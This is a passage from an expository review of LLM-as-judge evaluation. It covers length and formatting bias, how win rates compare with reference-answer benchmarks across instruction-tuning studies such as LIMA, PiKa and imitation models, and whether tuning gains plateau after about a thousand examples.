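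P = logistic( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ),

where logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). The parts are:

- θₘ and θ_b, the general strength of each model;
- Δ, the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, and s, the standard deviation of that difference;
- φ, the effect of length on the verdict, which the regression estimates separately for each tested model;
- γₓ, the difficulty of the prompt, and ψₘ and ψ_b, how much difficulty affects each model.

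The tanh function levels off, so going from slightly longer to much longer adds less and less. Once the regression has its estimates, setting Δ to zero makes the length term vanish, and the corrected win rate is the average over all prompts of what remains:

corrected win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic( (θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ).

Suppose a model is slightly weaker than its rival, with θₘ − θ_b = −0.4, and φ = 1. If we ignore prompt difficulty and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term adds tanh(1) ≈ 0.76, and the judge prefers that answer with probability logistic(0.36), or 59%. Without the length term, the probability is logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the weaker model wins most comparisons only because its answers are longer.

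The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. On the leaderboard, an older version of GPT-4 that wrote fairly short answers rose 20 places, while three open models near the top that wrote longer answers than GPT-4 Turbo fell eight places each. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the improvement wasn't quite statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07).

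Even after the correction, instructions to be brief or detailed moved Claude 2.1's win rate from 18.2% to 30.3%, a range of about 12 points, compared with 15 before. Some of that may be fair, since a more detailed answer can be a better one. The regression estimates the win rate at equal length, but it can't tell padding from useful content. If a model's longer answers are better because they include more, removing the effect of length can also remove part of the credit for that.

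Dubois and colleagues also note that they did not try to correct other known biases, such as a preference for lists or for the judge's own writing. A correction can include a term for each suspected bias, and Li and colleagues did this for Arena-Hard, controlling for length and for the use of headings, bold text and lists. Before the correction, telling Llama 3.1 70B to write in more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. After the correction, the same instruction lowered its score from 41.7 to 39.8. An instruction to use more formatting made almost no difference before the correction but lowered the score by about 7 points after it. Either the formatting instruction made the answers worse in some other way, or the correction was too large.

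Adjustments of this kind can't correct for factual errors that the judge missed, because the regression uses the judge's verdicts as its data. People can also manipulate LLM judges deliberately, so a high score is less convincing when a developer had a strong incentive to get one.

### The case for LLM judges

The best defence of LLM judges is that human raters often disagree with each other too. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers to the MT-Bench questions. When ties counted as a verdict, GPT-4 agreed with a human 66% of the time and two humans agreed 63% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. With ties left out, the figures were 85%, 81% and 50%. When people disagreed with GPT-4 and then saw its reasoning, they called its judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. The reasoning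 may have pointed out something they had missed, or it may only have been persuasive.

Agreement varied around these averages. GPT-4 and human raters agreed nearly 100% of the time when one model was much better than the other, but only about 70% of the time when the models were close. A claim that 1,000 examples match 50,000 compares close models, so it relies on GPT-4 when its judgments are least reliable as a substitute for human ones.

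People and LLM judges can also agree because they share a bias. *AlpacaEval*'s designers had seen that both prefer longer answers, and *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports from earlier work that rich formatting also sways both. The humans in these comparisons may not be typical users. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), the project from which AlpacaEval grew, started with 34 candidate raters and kept the 16 whose judgments matched the researchers' more than 70% of the time.

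Still, style is part of what people want from an assistant. A clear, complete and polite answer is easier to use than a terse or rude one, so a developer choosing between two models with the same knowledge has good reason to prefer the one that writes better. But AlpacaEval's documentation warns that automatic evaluators may favour style over factual accuracy and shouldn't replace human evaluation in high-stakes decisions such as releasing a model.

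### Do newer judges have the same biases?

Most of the evidence so far concerns judges from 2023 and 2024. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges released between 2024 and 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and collected about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with human experts on 79% to 85% of the items the experts hadn't called ties, about the same as GPT-4's rate in 2023.

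Norman and colleagues argue that such figures flatter the judges, because some agreement happens by chance. They prefer Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. On MT-Bench it ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Part of the drop probably has a simpler cause, however. The agreement figures leave out ties, while kappa appears to include them, and ties are the hardest verdicts to match. On untied items alone, with chance agreement at 50%, an agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.70.

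Position bias has almost disappeared in some judges but not in others. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the first and second answers almost equally often. GPT-5.4 leaned towards one position by about 8 percentage points, and the small model Qwen 3 8B by 19. Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so a judge can be consistent and still biased.

Studies disagree on whether model judges favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for any of the 21 judges. But they used only one set of judging instructions and compared ordinary answers, in which length and quality vary together. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested length bias more directly, using pairs in which the longer answer contained filler. Three of its judges clearly preferred the longer answer, Claude tended to prefer the shorter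 one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. When the shorter answer had been cut off, all of them usually chose the complete one. Length bias now seems to depend on the judge, so a correction or warning based on GPT-4 Turbo may not apply to its successors.

The explanations that LLM judges write do little to reveal bias, although Zheng and colleagues had counted them as an advantage of such judges. *The Silent Judge* (2025) added irrelevant labels to answers, such as a date or the kind of author, and found that they changed the verdicts of GPT-4o and a Gemini model. On one dataset, GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 16 percentage points towards answers labelled as recent. Neither judge mentioned the labels in its explanations, which cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

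Model judges have improved most clearly at recognising correct answers. *JudgeBench* (2024) pairs an objectively correct answer with an incorrect one. In the original tests, GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's judging instructions chose the correct answer 51% to 75% of the time, depending on the subject. Guessing would give 50%. Norman and colleagues ran the same benchmark in 2026 with their own instructions, and GPT-4o scored 67%, GPT-5.4 81%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 96%.

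The best-known small-data papers used GPT-4 or ChatGPT as the judge, both of which belong to the weaker generation. A 2026 judge might catch many of the errors they missed. Li and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one model on Arena-Hard at about $20, so repeating the old comparisons with a newer judge would be cheap wherever the compared models are still available.

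## Do win rates and tests with reference answers pick the same winner?

Feuer and colleagues compared win rates with scores on reference-answer tests across eight leading models from different developers, which differed in almost every way. Most small-data claims are about models that share a base model and differ mainly in their tuning data. Several research teams have scored such models both ways, and the two scores often favour different models.

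### A thousand chat examples against a thousand task examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used the same training recipe to tune one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a single task. The tasks were the school mathematics of GSM8K and the multi-hop questions of SubQA, which take two steps to answer. One SubQA question asks which government post was held by the woman who played a certain film character, so the model has to identify Shirley Temple first. They measured accuracy, then had GPT-4o compare the answers using LIMA's judging instructions.

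| | GSM8K | SubQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, LIMA-tuned model | 14.7% | 21% |
| Accuracy, task-tuned model | 46.5% | 36% |
| GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-tuned model | 84.4% | 20% |
| GPT-4o preferred the task-tuned model | 0.24% | 57% |
| GPT-4o preferred neither | 14.2% | 23% |

On mathematics, the LIMA-tuned model was less accurate than the task-tuned model but won almost every decided comparison. It was right on at most 14.7% of the problems, so on at least 69.7% of them GPT-4o preferred an answer that the test had marked wrong. The task-tuned model was wrong on only 53.5%, so GPT-4o must have chosen a wrong answer over a right one on at least 16% of the problems.

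That calculation relies on the accuracy scores, and the 14.7% may be too low. The task-tuned model had learned GSM8K's format, which ends with four hash signs and the final number, but the LIMA-tuned model hadn't, and it saw no worked examples in the prompt. Raghavendra and colleagues used a standard evaluation framework but don't state how it found the final answer in each response. If it looked for the hash signs, it would have marked a correct answer in ordinary prose as wrong.

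The score also looks low next to other results. *PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports GSM8K scores of 47% to 67% for the same base model tuned on eight general instruction datasets, with five worked examples in each prompt. The comparison is rough, because those datasets were at least a hundred times larger than LIMA's and some contained mathematics. Still, part of the LIMA-tuned model's deficit probably came from the format of its answers or the lack of worked examples. Measuring how much would require re-marking its responses by hand.

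SubQA doesn't have this problem because Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o grade each response against an answer key instead of matching text, which misses correct answers in different words. The task-tuned model still scored 15 points higher, although with only 100 questions the 95% interval for that lead runs from about 3 to 27 points. This time the judge also preferred the more accurate model, possibly because the SubQA training answers end with a plain sentence giving the final answer, while the mathematics answers are terse chains of sub-questions that look odd in a chat.

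A third experiment used 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended, so the model couldn't have known about them. Each prompt included the relevant event and a question about it. On questions that needed a second reasoning step, the base model got 34% right and the LIMA-tuned model 48%. A model tuned on about 2,700 SubQA examples, which train the type of reasoning in the test, got 71%.

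Both sides of the mathematics and SubQA comparisons had 1,000 examples, so the comparisons show that the content of a small dataset matters a great deal, and that a win rate can fail to reflect this. They aren't evidence for large datasets. The same paper separately studies how accuracy grows with the number of task examples.

### LIMA's data on 34 benchmarks

Jha and colleagues tuned two MosaicML base models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or the company's "Instruct" collections. These collections contain between 56,000 and 60,000 examples of tasks such as summarising, answering factual questions and reading a passage. They also tuned models on random samples of the collections, and on a random sample combined with LIMA's data.

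The tests with reference answers were 34 benchmarks in five categories, with scores adjusted for guessing. The win rates come from LIMA's 300 test prompts, with GPT-4 comparing the responses. The table gives the results for the 30B model. The averages without reading comprehension are calculated from the published category scores.

| Tuning data | Examples | All five categories | Reading comprehension | Other four categories | Win rate against LIMA-tuned model |
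|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.429 | 0.484 | 0.415 | not reported |
| LIMA | 1,000 | 0.439 | 0.456 | 0.435 | – |
| Random Instruct sample | 1,000 | 0.466 | 0.582 | 0.438 | 20.5% |
| LIMA plus the random sample | 2,000 | 0.452 | 0.512 | 0.437 | 46.7% |
| All of Instruct | 56,200 | 0.461 | 0.602 | 0.426 | 39.3% |

GPT-4 strongly preferred the LIMA-tuned model to the one tuned on 1,000 random Instruct examples, but the latter scored higher on the benchmarks, though only by 2.7 points. Reading comprehension accounts for 2.5 of those points. On the other four categories, the LIMA-tuned model was level with the random-sample model and slightly ahead of the one tuned on the full collection. Instruct has many reading-comprehension examples, so it isn't surprising that training on it helped most there.

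The scoring rules may also have lowered the LIMA-tuned model's scores. On question-answering tasks, the test suite counts a response as correct only if it begins with the right answer, so a response that opens with a polite sentence fails. Tuning on LIMA's data lowered the reading comprehension score below the base model's, and a change in response style seems a likelier cause than a loss of reading ability. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the program checks which option the model assigns the highest probability, without the model writing a response.

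The model tuned on the combined dataset of 2,000 examples won 46.7% of comparisons against the LIMA-tuned model, close enough to 50% that the difference could be chance. Its benchmark average fell about halfway between those of the models tuned on each part alone. Jha and colleagues describe this as good performance on both kinds of evaluation, which is fair given the alternatives. But when they repeated the comparison with 300 prompts from Instruct's test set, the LIMA-tuned model beat the combined one by 66.9% to 33.1%.

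GPT-4's preference remained when the prompts came from the rival collection, so the overlap between LIMA's training and test prompts probably isn't the main reason for it.

The 7B results were similar but weaker. GPT-4 preferred the LIMA-tuned model to one tuned on 5,000 random Instruct examples 59.1% of the time, although the LIMA-tuned model had a lower benchmark average (0.341 against 0.356). GPT-4 preferred a model tuned on both datasets to the LIMA-tuned one 65.1% of the time, so adding the Instruct examples improved the win rate as well.

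Jha and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost, so benchmark differences of a point or so could be noise. LIMA's curated dataset and the random Instruct samples were both small, so neither result depends on a large dataset.

### Larger datasets that teach a manner

Two well-known 2023 papers found similar disagreements with much more tuning data. Both are about style, though they are sometimes cited in arguments about small datasets.

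Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tuned open models on conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted online or gathered in public datasets. They had roughly 87,000 examples from three sources, and their largest training set held 150 million tokens, about 200 times as many as LIMA's. They removed duplicates and non-English conversations but didn't select for quality the way Zhou and colleagues had.

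About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers left out coding prompts because they thought crowd workers couldn't review them reliably. This was sensible, but it removed one of the areas where the models were weakest.

The same models gained nothing over their base models on MMLU, on coding problems or on Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions. On Natural Questions, LLaMA 13B scored 20 before it was tuned on the ChatGPT conversations and 15 afterward. ChatGPT scored 31. Format may again explain some of the drop, since the test requires an exact match with a short answer and conversational models write long ones. But MMLU is multiple choice, so format is a less convincing explanation there.

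The models had learned ChatGPT's way of writing. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, the model with the most tuning data 81%, and ChatGPT itself, answering a second time, 83%. GPT-4 found an authoritative tone in 57% of the base model's answers and 98% of the tuned model's. In one of the paper's examples, the tuned model explains a machine-learning method with an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT does, but its explanation is entirely wrong.

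When Gudibande and colleagues instead used 6,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs resembling Natural Questions, LLaMA 13B's score rose to 27. A small dataset worked better than a large one on a test it closely matched. The pairs may have taught the model some facts, or only how to give the short answers the test accepts.

Gudibande and colleagues criticise how tuned models are evaluated, but they don't reject the superficial alignment hypothesis. They agree that pretraining is the main source of a model's abilities, and they recommend building better base models over collecting more imitation data. They object to concluding from a good preference score that a tuned model has caught up with ChatGPT.

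*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) compared 12 public instruction datasets and two mixtures of them by tuning LLaMA 13B on each. None of the datasets was small: they ranged from about 15,000 to 210,000 examples, some written by people and others by OpenAI's models. GPT-4 judged each tuned model against DaVinci003 on AlpacaEval. The table shows six of the datasets.

| Tuning data | Examples | Average length of training responses (tokens) | MMLU | GSM8K | Win rate against DaVinci003 |
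|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan V2 (older benchmark tasks) | 100,000 | 31 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 3.2% |
| CoT (step-by-step reasoning) | 100,000 | 53 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 6.0% |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | 65 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 21.9% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 52,002 | 162 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 63.1% |
| Open Assistant (written by volunteers) | 34,795 | 213 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 58.1% |
| ShareGPT (users' chats with assistants) | 168,864 | 358 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 70.5% |

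The model with the best MMLU score of all 14 had the lowest win rate. The dataset that helped most with mathematics produced a model that beat DaVinci003 only 6% of the time. The two versions of Alpaca are the same size, but one has longer responses, written with GPT-4. The model trained on that version had a win rate nearly three times as high as the other's, but its MMLU score was only two points higher.

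Across the 13B models, win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in a model's responses. Its correlations with test scores, calculated here from the published results for all 14 models, were much weaker. They were 0.28 for MMLU, 0.34 for GSM8K, 0.44 for a set of difficult reasoning tasks, 0.74 for coding and −0.61 for questions in other languages. With 14 models, only those for coding and other languages are clearly different from zero.

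The 0.96 correlation doesn't prove that GPT-4 was rewarding length, because datasets with long responses often came from stronger models and their answers may also have been better. Wang and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 was simply counting words, but they recommend using preference scores only as part of a wider evaluation.

They also found a case where people disagreed with the judge. GPT-4 gave a 7B model tuned on a mixture of human and GPT data a win rate of 48.6%, and a 65B model tuned only on human-written data 43.4%. The 65B model scored far higher on GSM8K, at 60% against 25%, and did better when 18 researchers and students marked individual responses as acceptable or not. They could accept a response only if it answered the request and had no significant errors, so they had to look for mistakes, which someone choosing the more helpful of two answers might not do.

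### PiKa and the claim to beat Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Yin and colleagues built PiKa, a dataset of 30,000 examples, by having GPT-4o take on different personas and write difficult questions, then produce several answers to each. A reward model chose the best answer. They report that models tuned on PiKa outperformed Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's official assistant version of the same base model, which they say Meta tuned on more than 10 million examples.

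The table adds OpenHermes 2.5, a larger open dataset from the same comparison. The first two scores are win rates judged by GPT-4o, and the AlpacaEval figures include the length correction. The rest come from tests with reference answers: ARC (school science), HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), MMLU and GSM8K.

| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Tuned on PiKa | Tuned on OpenHermes 2.5 |
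|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning examples | over 10 million | 30,000 | 1 million |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 28.4 | 32.8 | 12.4 |
| Arena-Hard | 24.5 | 33.5 | 7.7 |
| MMLU | 67.8 | 62.9 | 65.7 |
| ARC | 61.5 | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| HellaSwag | 78.7 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 52.5 | 52.5 | 51.4 |
| WinoGrande | 72.1 | 73.0 | 76.1 |
| GSM8K | 71.7 | 52.8 | 67.0 |
| Average of the six tests | 67.4 | 63.5 | 67.1 |

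PiKa's model leads on both judged benchmarks but trails Meta's by 19 points on mathematics and 5 on MMLU, where it had the lowest score of the ten models compared. The OpenHermes model nearly matches Meta's on the six tests but scores poorly on the judged benchmarks. The two kinds of score therefore rank the two open datasets in opposite orders.

Without GSM8K, the gap between PiKa's model and Meta's falls from 3.9 points to 0.9, so most of it comes from mathematics. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of mathematical prompts in PiKa, and plan to add more. They included the six tests to check whether tuning on PiKa preserved the model's abilities, and conclude that its better instruction-following did not come "at the expense of general capabilities". But checking this would require scores for the untuned base model, which they don't list.

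PiKa's judged lead also varies with the comparison. When GPT-4o compared PiKa's model directly with Meta's on AlpacaEval, PiKa's won 50.3% of the time before the length correction and 52.4% after it. The reported uncertainty is about 1.7 points, so this is close to a tie. The 9-point lead on Arena-Hard is more convincing.

Length doesn't seem to explain the lead, because the two models' answers were almost equally long on average. A bigger worry is that GPT-4o both wrote the training data and judged the results. Yin and colleagues repeated the AlpacaEval comparison with GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini as judges, and PiKa's model still led by 3 to 4 points after the length correction, but those judges are also OpenAI models. The researchers used Google's Gemini models to rate the quality of the training data, but not to judge the tuned models.

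Another of their experiments is hard to interpret for the same reason. When they used Llama 3 70B Instruct instead of GPT-4o to write the data, keeping the prompts equally difficult, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 31.0% to 14.6%. The weaker model probably wrote worse answers, but GPT-4o may also prefer models that write like GPT-4o, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

PiKa is 30 times the size of LIMA's dataset and is small only compared with datasets of several hundred thousand examples. The results are good evidence that heavily filtered data like PiKa can produce a model whose chat responses GPT-4o rates as highly as those of a commercial assistant, but they don't support the broader claim of parity with Meta's model.

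### When the two kinds of score agree

Win rates and tests with reference answers usually pick the same winner when the base models differ. Wang and colleagues tuned four sizes of LLaMA on the same mixture of data. From the 7B to the 65B version, the MMLU score rose from 44.8 to 59.2, GSM8K from 25 to 59, and the win rate from 48.6% to 61.8%. Human raters also preferred the larger model. Gudibande and colleagues also found that a larger base model improved both ratings and benchmark scores.

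Win rates and tests with reference answers can disagree even when the base models differ greatly, if the tuning data differ too. In Wang and colleagues' results, a 13B model tuned on ShareGPT had a higher win rate than a 65B model tuned on the mixture (70.5% against 61.8%) but solved less than half as many mathematics problems.

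## Does performance stop improving after about a thousand examples?

Most of the comparisons so far are between different datasets, whereas the plateau claim is about adding more of the same kind of data. If examples beyond the first thousand or so add nothing, a developer with a thousand good ones can stop collecting. The main evidence for the claim is a short experiment in the LIMA paper.

### LIMA's flat curve

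Zhou and colleagues ran the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, not the 65-billion-parameter model they had compared with GPT-4. They tuned it on samples of their filtered Stack Exchange data, the largest 16 times the size of the smallest. Each tuned model wrote five answers to every test prompt, and ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 6. Doubling the training set did not raise the average grade.

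The smallest sample probably had 2,000 examples, in which case the curve runs from 2,000 to 32,000 and doesn't cover the range around 1,000. According to a footnote, the 7B model could be tuned on 1,000 examples, but using at least 2,000 "improved stability". This is weak evidence that the second thousand examples helped.

A flat curve on this scale could mean that the model has learned everything more data of this kind could teach it, as the plateau claim requires, though other causes are possible. Even then, the plateau would apply only to the abilities the prompts test, and most of the prompts are requests for things like advice, recipes and stories, not calculations or working code.

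The grader may also have missed real improvements. ChatGPT here means GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4, which accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials when used as a judge. ChatGPT's grades on the same 1-to-6 scale did differ by half a point between models tuned on 2,000 filtered and 2,000 unfiltered Stack Exchange examples. But the filters mainly selected for length and style, and a grader that detects those differences may still miss a slight gain in accuracy. Model graders can detect the effect of quantity, though. In the AlpacaGasus experiments, models tuned on 3,000 and 6,000 examples got lower grades than one tuned on all 9,229.

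Zhou and colleagues favour the remaining explanation, that the prompts were too alike. All the extra examples came from one family of websites, and the paper's introduction claims diminishing returns only for adding data "without also scaling up prompt diversity", which is a much narrower claim than the slogan. They also took the highest-rated questions on each site first, so the larger samples probably included weaker ones.

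With one data source and one grader, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

### Curves on tests with reference answers

Raghavendra and colleagues replaced the grader with tests that have reference answers. They tuned base models on 0, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples of a single task, stopping when the data ran out. The tasks were:

- school mathematics, with GSM8K's own training problems;
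- multi-hop questions, with SubQA;
- coding, with a set of programming examples made for the StarCoder models;
- instruction following, tested on IFEval, whose prompts contain requirements that a program can check, such as avoiding commas.

For instruction following they used two training sets. Conifer's prompts contain many constraints, as IFEval's do, while Dolly consists of ordinary requests without them.

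Scores kept rising with more data on all the tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues fitted each curve with a power law,

P = a · D^(1/b),

where P is the score and D the number of examples. The coefficient a sets the height of the curve, and b sets how slowly it climbs. Doubling the data multiplies the score by 2^(1/b), whatever the starting point.

For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. With 1,000 examples the formula gives

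19.47 × 1000^(1/7.66) = 19.47 × 2.46 ≈ 48%.

The measured accuracy at that size was 46.5%, so the formula fits well there. With all 7,500 examples, it gives about 62%. By the formula, accuracy can therefore rise another 14 points after the first thousand examples, but this takes 6,500 more examples. The table applies the same calculation to the published coefficients for all five training sets.

| Training data, Llama 3 8B | b | Fitted score at 100 | At 1,000 | At the largest size | Gain per doubling |
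|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.66 | 35.5 | 48.0 | 62.4 (7,500) | 9.5% |
| Multi-hop questions | 7.77 | 20.9 | 28.1 | 31.9 (2,700) | 9.3% |
| Coding | 23.43 | 33.0 | 36.4 | 40.2 (10,000) | 3.0% |
| Instructions, Conifer | 11.90 | 45.7 | 55.5 | 63.5 (5,000) | 6.0% |
| Instructions, Dolly | 21.12 | 38.5 | 42.9 | 47.9 (10,000) | 3.3% |

The gains per doubling are proportional, so 9.5% of a score of 48 is about 4.6 points.

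Mathematics and Conifer clearly have not plateaued at 1,000 examples. Coding is less clear, since ten times as much data adds under 4 points. Stopping at a few thousand coding examples would lose little, and a noisy test might not show the difference.

The two instruction-following rows use the same model and test, but the Conifer curve rises almost twice as fast. Raghavendra and colleagues also split Conifer into easy prompts and hard ones with more constraints, and again found that scores rose faster with better data. How soon a curve seems to flatten therefore depends on what the extra examples contain, which fits Zhou and colleagues' explanation of their result.

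The evidence for a power law is weaker than the evidence for an upward trend. Each curve has only four or five nonzero dataset sizes, and the formula has two adjustable coefficients, so other slowly rising curves would probably fit about as well. On multi-hop questions, the formula gives 28% at 1,000 examples, while the measured score was 36%. That test has only 100 questions, so the gap could be chance. The formula also can't hold indefinitely, because it would put mathematics accuracy above 100% beyond about 280,000 examples.

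Contamination doesn't seem to explain the trend. Raghavendra and colleagues repeated the mathematics test on GSM1k, a newer set of similar problems, and accuracy rose with more data there too.

The results for larger models support part of the superficial alignment hypothesis. On the fitted curves, Llama 3 70B tuned on 1,000 mathematics examples scores 69%, while the 8B model tuned on all 7,500 scores 62%. Using the better base model raised the score more than using 7.5 times as much tuning data. But the larger model also gained more from extra examples, about 17 points between 1,000 and 7,500, compared with 15 for the smaller one. If pretraining had made tuning data less important, one would expect the 70B model to level off sooner.

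### Format settles early, reasoning doesn't

To find out what models learned from the later examples, Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers of the untuned base model and of models tuned on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. GPT-4o checked each answer separately for format errors, reasoning errors and, in mathematics, arithmetic errors. The format to learn was a chain of sub-questions and answers, followed by the final result.

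Format errors had mostly leveled off after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew. A model tuned on 100 examples could therefore seem to have learned the task because it laid out its work correctly, even though the work was often wrong. This is direct evidence for the manner claim, from far fewer than a thousand examples.

The paper also reports that the total number of mistakes correlates more strongly with reasoning errors than with format errors. For Llama 3 8B, the squared correlations are 0.98 for reasoning and 0.93 for format on mathematics, and 0.99 and 0.83 on multi-hop questions. These figures add little, because each appears to rest on only four models and because a wrong answer to a word problem nearly always contains a reasoning error, so total mistakes and reasoning errors would rise and fall together anyway.

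Fewer reasoning errors also don't necessarily mean that the model gained a new ability. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that tuning may instead teach a model to apply reasoning it already had. Their experiment can't show which explanation is right, and the defense of the hypothesis depends on that question remaining open.

### More examples or more training?

Each model trained for three epochs, so a larger dataset also meant more parameter updates. Some of the improvement might come from the extra training rather than the extra examples. Raghavendra and colleagues reduced this problem by using smaller batches for smaller datasets, after finding that batch size had "a big effect" at those sizes. The number of updates below is three times the number of examples, divided by the batch size.

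| Examples | Batch size, 8B models | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 150 |
| 500 | 8 | 188 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 375 |
| 5,000 | 16 | 938 |
| 7,500 | 16 | 1,406 |

From 100 to 7,500 examples, the data grow 75-fold and the number of updates grows about ninefold. This confound is smaller than it would be with a fixed batch size, but it remains. A direct test would train the 1,000-example model for about 11 epochs, giving it as many updates as the 7,500-example model, but the paper has no such control. Three epochs is also short for a small dataset (LIMA trained for 15), and training settings can change which of two datasets looks better.

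Two observations suggest that the number of updates isn't the whole explanation. The models learned the required format within 150 updates, so even the smallest runs were long enough to learn something. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, which kept the number of epochs fixed, the largest dataset would have had 16 times as many updates as the smallest, but grades didn't improve. That result doesn't settle the question for mathematics, because the grades may not have measured the kind of ability that more training improves. The slopes in the fitted curves are best read as upper estimates of what the extra examples contributed.

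### Dataset size across many sources

Feuer and colleagues used a different method to conclude that "more is more in alignment." They gathered versions of Llama 3 8B tuned on many public datasets, training some themselves, and scored them on about 152,000 questions with reference answers, drawn from existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety. They then fitted a straight line to each score, and to the Arena-Hard score, against the logarithm of dataset size.

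The table shows R², the share of the variation in scores that the line accounts for. The second column also includes models built on another base model, Mistral 7B.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B only | With Mistral 7B models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Instruction following | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Safety | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.28 | 0.26 |

Dataset size predicts the reference-answer scores well and the judged score poorly. If that holds generally, a researcher who looked only at a judged score could easily conclude that quantity doesn't matter. Because the relationship is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in data adds the same number of points, so returns diminish steeply here too.

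But each point on the graph is a different dataset, with its own prompts, writers or generating models, and mix of tasks, so size didn't vary independently of source. Feuer and colleagues don't report training on different-sized samples of one dataset. Large public collections often combine many smaller ones, so they may do better because they are more varied. Training length also varied. The models that the researchers trained themselves stopped after two epochs or 10,000 updates, whichever came first, so those trained on the smallest datasets had the least training.

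The paper's own figures show how much the source matters. Three of the larger datasets compare as follows:

| Tuning data | Examples | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 200,000 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| Tulu mixture | 330,000 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Magpie | 450,000 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |

Magpie is the largest dataset, but the model tuned on it does worse than the Tulu model on all three groups of tests and no better than the UltraChat model overall. The Magpie model has by far the highest judged score, though.

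Size was an even poorer guide to performance for datasets devoted to one subject. A model tuned on MetaMath, a set of 400,000 mathematics problems, scored 3.3 on the mathematics tests, against 3.5 for a model tuned on 106,000 general examples written by people. These tests are much harder than GSM8K. Feuer and colleagues conclude that more data without more varied prompts gives poorer results, which is close to what Zhou and colleagues concluded from their flat curve. The MetaMath result also suggests that the steady gains Raghavendra and colleagues found may not carry over to harder mathematics, because they trained and tested their mathematics models on GSM8K problems.

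### Measuring alignment in bits

Defenders of the superficial alignment hypothesis can accept that scores keep rising after a thousand examples, because the rise counts against the hypothesis only if the later examples supply substantial knowledge or ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues give the most careful version of this reply and try to measure how much information it takes to adapt a base model to a task.

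They define a task T by its possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a function that scores each answer. The score of a program P is its average score over inputs drawn from that distribution. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is then the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

If the program can also use the weights θ of a pretrained model, the same definition gives the conditional complexity C(T_δ | θ). The difference C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ) is the information the model contains about the task. A program that solves grade-school word problems would presumably be very long without a language model, since it would have to handle ordinary English, but it may be very short with one.

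No procedure can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built actual programs and measured those. The length of any program that reaches a score is an upper limit on the complexity at that score. They counted the Python script and any data or parameters it contained, but not standard software libraries.

The programs adapted the model in one of three ways:

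- **Prompting.** The program contains a few examples and puts them in front of each question.
- **Training on a subset.** The program contains some training examples and tunes the model on them before it answers.
- **Adding parameters.** The program contains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that the researchers had trained beforehand.

Examples take up less space than one might expect because the program uses the base model to compress them. A token to which the model gives probability q takes about −log₂(q) bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about 10. Text that the base model predicts well therefore takes up almost no space. This fits the hypothesis well, since the model has little to learn from such text.

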